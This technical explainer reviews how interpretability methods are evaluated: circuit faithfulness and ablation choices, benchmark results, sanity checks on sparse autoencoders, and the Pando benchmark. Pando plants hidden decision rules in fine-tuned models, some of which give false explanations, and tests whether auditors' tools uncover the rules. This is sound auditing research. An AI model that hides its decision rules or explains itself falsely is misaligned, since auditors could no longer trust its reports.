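The score also depends on whether averages are taken before or after comparing the circuit with the full model. Suppose the model's preferences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives 100%. Comparing each sentence separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Kevin Wang and colleagues had compared averages, and averaging the percentages instead gave much higher scores. Some single sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

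Replacing activations with zeros or noise can push the model far outside its normal range, as grey pixels do to an image classifier. Replacing them with averages or with activations from other sentences keeps the model closer to that range. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from a second, counterfactual input, so that each part takes a value it would really produce. The combination of values may still never occur, like the input (0, 1) to the fever alarm.

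### The right circuit depends on the ablation

The tool Tracr compiles a program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know what every part does. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled model that reports, at each point in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are x. The model uses only the characters' positions from one of its connections. These positions are the same in every text, so swapping in activations from another text changes nothing the model uses, and by this test the connection is not part of the circuit. Replacing the activations with zeros would remove the positions, so under that ablation the connection is part of the circuit.

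Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods using the zero-ablation circuit as the truth, and the methods did not fully recover it. But all three searched by swapping in activations from other texts, or by approximating such swaps. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections and compared all three with the circuit that fits this kind of ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

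Even when a network is fully known, researchers have to decide what the task includes, just as they have to choose a baseline for Integrated Gradients. For the sentence about Mary, replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that both makes the network output a name and selects which name, while replacing them with averages tests only for the selection.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

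Mueller and colleagues standardised these choices in a benchmark with four tasks: the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Its faithfulness formula also subtracts what remains when everything is ablated:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over the counterfactual input's answer, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the empty circuit. Each search method produces circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections up, and the benchmark plots f against size. The performance ratio is the area under this curve, so it rewards finding parts that help with the task. The model distance, which is best at 0, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so it rewards matching the model, including its faults.

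The two scores can favour very different circuits. On the name task, one method had a performance ratio of 3.20 and a distance of 0.04 for Gemma-2, a small language model from Google. Circuits with an average f of 3.20 must have a distance of at least 2.20, so the two scores must come from different circuits. Presumably one set was chosen using the sign of each connection's effect and the other ignoring it. A circuit that prefers the right name three times as strongly as the model does would help someone find the parts that support the answer, but it would describe the model badly.

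Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit for the name task, following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench. On this network, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports results from a competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, and the table shows some of them for the name task. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection.

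| Search method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| the same, with gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| the same, with gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
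| keeping only connections with a stable sign | not tested | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| scoring whole paths | not tested | 0.02 | 0.57 |

The good methods clearly beat the random control. Attribution patching with average values comes second on the known circuit but does much worse than the other attribution methods on GPT-2. The distance test ablates with counterfactual values, so it may favour methods that search with the same values, much as a deletion test favours attributions that share its baseline. But the known circuit is in a single network, so small differences in that column may not mean much.

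The distance also gives little weight to small circuits, the ones people can study. If a method's circuits recover nothing with 1% of the connections and everything with 2%, the area lost is only about 0.015, which is similar to the gaps between the leading methods. A method that recovered nothing with half the connections would score about 0.75, roughly the same as random selection.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

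Eight methods in the competition had a distance of 0.02 or 0.03 on GPT-2, but they could have found different circuits. Suppose two attention heads each supply the right name at full strength, and the output is the larger of the two signals. Either head alone then has a faithfulness of 100%, but disabling it would not change the output, because the other head would still supply the name.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for learned features. Several features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the true cause, which makes the features hard to use for debugging. For circuits, a partial check is to ablate only the circuit. In the example, the behaviour would survive, so the engineer would know that another part of the network can also produce it.

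### How researchers score a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how strongly each learned feature is present, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds the directions up:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, zⱼ is the strength of feature j, dⱼ is its direction and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …), which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers then report the number of active features and the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than using the average activation every time.

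An autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without learning the features that the model uses. Suppose a model represents French text in one direction and questions in another, at right angles, each with strength 1 for a French question. If the sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, an autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ on a French question. A single feature that points midway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. If French questions are common, training may favour the merged feature.

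*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable.

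When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is less surprising because the rarest features appeared only about three times in a million examples.

### Controls with random parts

Researchers also score autoencoders on downstream tests. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. In sparse probing, researchers train a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most useful feature. In causal editing, they transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The aim is for the model to place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken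 there.

Korznikov and colleagues ran these tests on autoencoders with random parts. One control fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same to the encoder's weights. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to the random starting direction at least 0.8. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

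| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In automated interpretation, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders and the usual tests cannot confirm that the features are meaningful.

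It is too strong to say that the controls match the trained autoencoder. The paper's headline comparison uses the frozen decoder's result for probing and the soft-frozen decoder's for everything else, and no single control did that well on every measure. Across the layers and models tested, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the controls do equally well.

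The scores also look closer than they are because their baseline is about 0.5 rather than 0. Random guessing scores 0.5 in probing. Causal editing averages success at changing the country and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than no edit. On a later layer, even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish it from weaker methods or no edit at all.

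The soft-frozen decoder did best of the controls, but it is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still move a feature a long way towards something meaningful. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. That is better evidence for their argument, although a feature could still reach a similarity of 0.31 to a new direction.

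Korznikov and colleagues answer the possible objection that features are meaningful in groups rather than one by one. They say that people label and manipulate features individually, and that the trained autoencoders led the best control by only 3% to 8% when the probe could use five features. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against autoencoders, and suggest that new designs should have to beat their controls clearly.

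Other controls are less favourable to autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than the network's ordinary neurons for locating a concept so that it could be manipulated. The best method they tested, distributed alignment search, learns from labelled examples of the concept. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and, according to Korznikov and colleagues, still found features. An untrained network's activations still differ from word to word, so a feature could probably follow the text without reflecting anything the network had learned. Attribution maps that change little when the weights are randomised raise the same concern.

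### Do learned features repeat across seeds?

Often they do not. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and report that when an autoencoder is retrained on the same data with a different seed, often fewer than half of its features stay the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or specialised ones vary. Groups of related features may be more consistent than single ones.

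Here the explained model stays the same and only its description changes, whereas each of the two fever alarms had its own correct attribution. Low overlap does not prove that the features are wrong. If a network had 100,000 real features and an autoencoder had room for 50,000, two runs could each find a random half, and about half of each list would appear in the other. But a researcher who named one feature as the cause of a behaviour could not count on a second run to find it.

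The training data also matters. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted data to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable the features are across seeds as well as how good the reconstruction is, and treating the features as one valid approximation among several.

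To trace circuits made of learned features, researchers use replacement models, which replace every MLP with a sparse approximation called a cross-layer transcoder. In an 18-layer model, the full replacement gave the same most likely next word as the original on only about half of the prompts. For a single prompt, researchers can make the match exact by copying the original's attention patterns and adding a correction for each remaining error. This exact match isn't evidence that the approximation is good, because the corrections make up for errors of any size. For example, if the approximation gives 7 where the original gives 10, the correction adds 3.

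### Pando

An auditor might predict what a model will do by using tools that examine its internals, or by questioning it. A tool may then seem to uncover a hidden rule that a few questions would have revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and design a benchmark that controls how much the model's explanations reveal about the rule.

The researchers trained each model to follow a decision tree by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples of the tree's decisions, and kept only models that were over 95% accurate. In one scenario, the input describes a car in ten fields, such as brand, colour and price, and the model outputs whether to buy it. The other two scenarios concern choosing films and detecting policy violations. Each tree uses one to four fields.

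Some models learned to give only the answer. Others learned to add the true reason, and a third group learned to add a false reason based on a second tree that shared no fields with the first. There were 720 models in total, 20 for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation.

The auditor in these tests is a language model, GPT-5.1. It receives ten random inputs with the explained model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool for the same inputs, and writes down the rule it infers. A second language model, GPT-4.1, uses that rule to predict the explained model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage it predicts correctly.

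| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a gradient method that changes how the signal passes back through the network. The logit lens reads intermediate activations as if they were the final output. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for an explanation worked best. In the other two cases, only the gradient methods consistently improved the results. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points in those two cases.

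Accuracy understates how much relevance patching revealed. Without explanations from the model, the auditor's F1 score for naming the right fields was 78.4 with relevance patching and 61.6 without any tool. For trees with four fields, relevance patching raised F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Knowing the right fields is not enough to recover the rule for such a tree, because ten examples can reach at most ten of its 16 end points.

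Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The quantity I is the mutual information, in natural-logarithm units, between the answer Y and the tool's output W for someone who already has the examples D, the explanation V and the new input X. If I = 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If a truthful explanation already reveals the rule, I is close to 0.

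The limit applies to the best possible predictor, and the auditor is less accurate than that. One control had no access to the model's internals but assumed that the rule was a tree. It took a majority vote over trees that fitted the ten examples and reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three cases, about the same as the gradient. Relevance patching scored 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points higher. Some of the tools' benefit may therefore come from compensating for the auditor's poor use of the examples. However, the vote was worse at naming the fields, with an F1 score of 68.0 when there were no explanations, so relevance patching added information from inside the model.

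To see why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues measured what determined the scores each tool gave to the fields. After accounting for a field's identity and value, whether it belonged to the rule explained a further 55.5% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, 2.3% for the logit lens and 0.1% for autoencoder features. The logit lens scores mostly reflected the field's identity.

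They then had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditing method. It tested 78 variants on the car scenario but found no new kind of useful signal. The best variant scored 82.7% on that scenario, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. On the other two scenarios, the variant scored 80.6% and relevance patching scored 79.2%.

Pando's design suits gradients, because the answer is a list of input fields and a gradient gives each field a score. The autoencoders also came from GemmaScope, a public collection trained before these rules were planted in Gemma, so they may have no features for the rules. The poor result is a reason for auditors to be cautious about using ready-made autoencoders on a fine-tuned model, but it is weaker evidence about autoencoders trained on that model's own activations.
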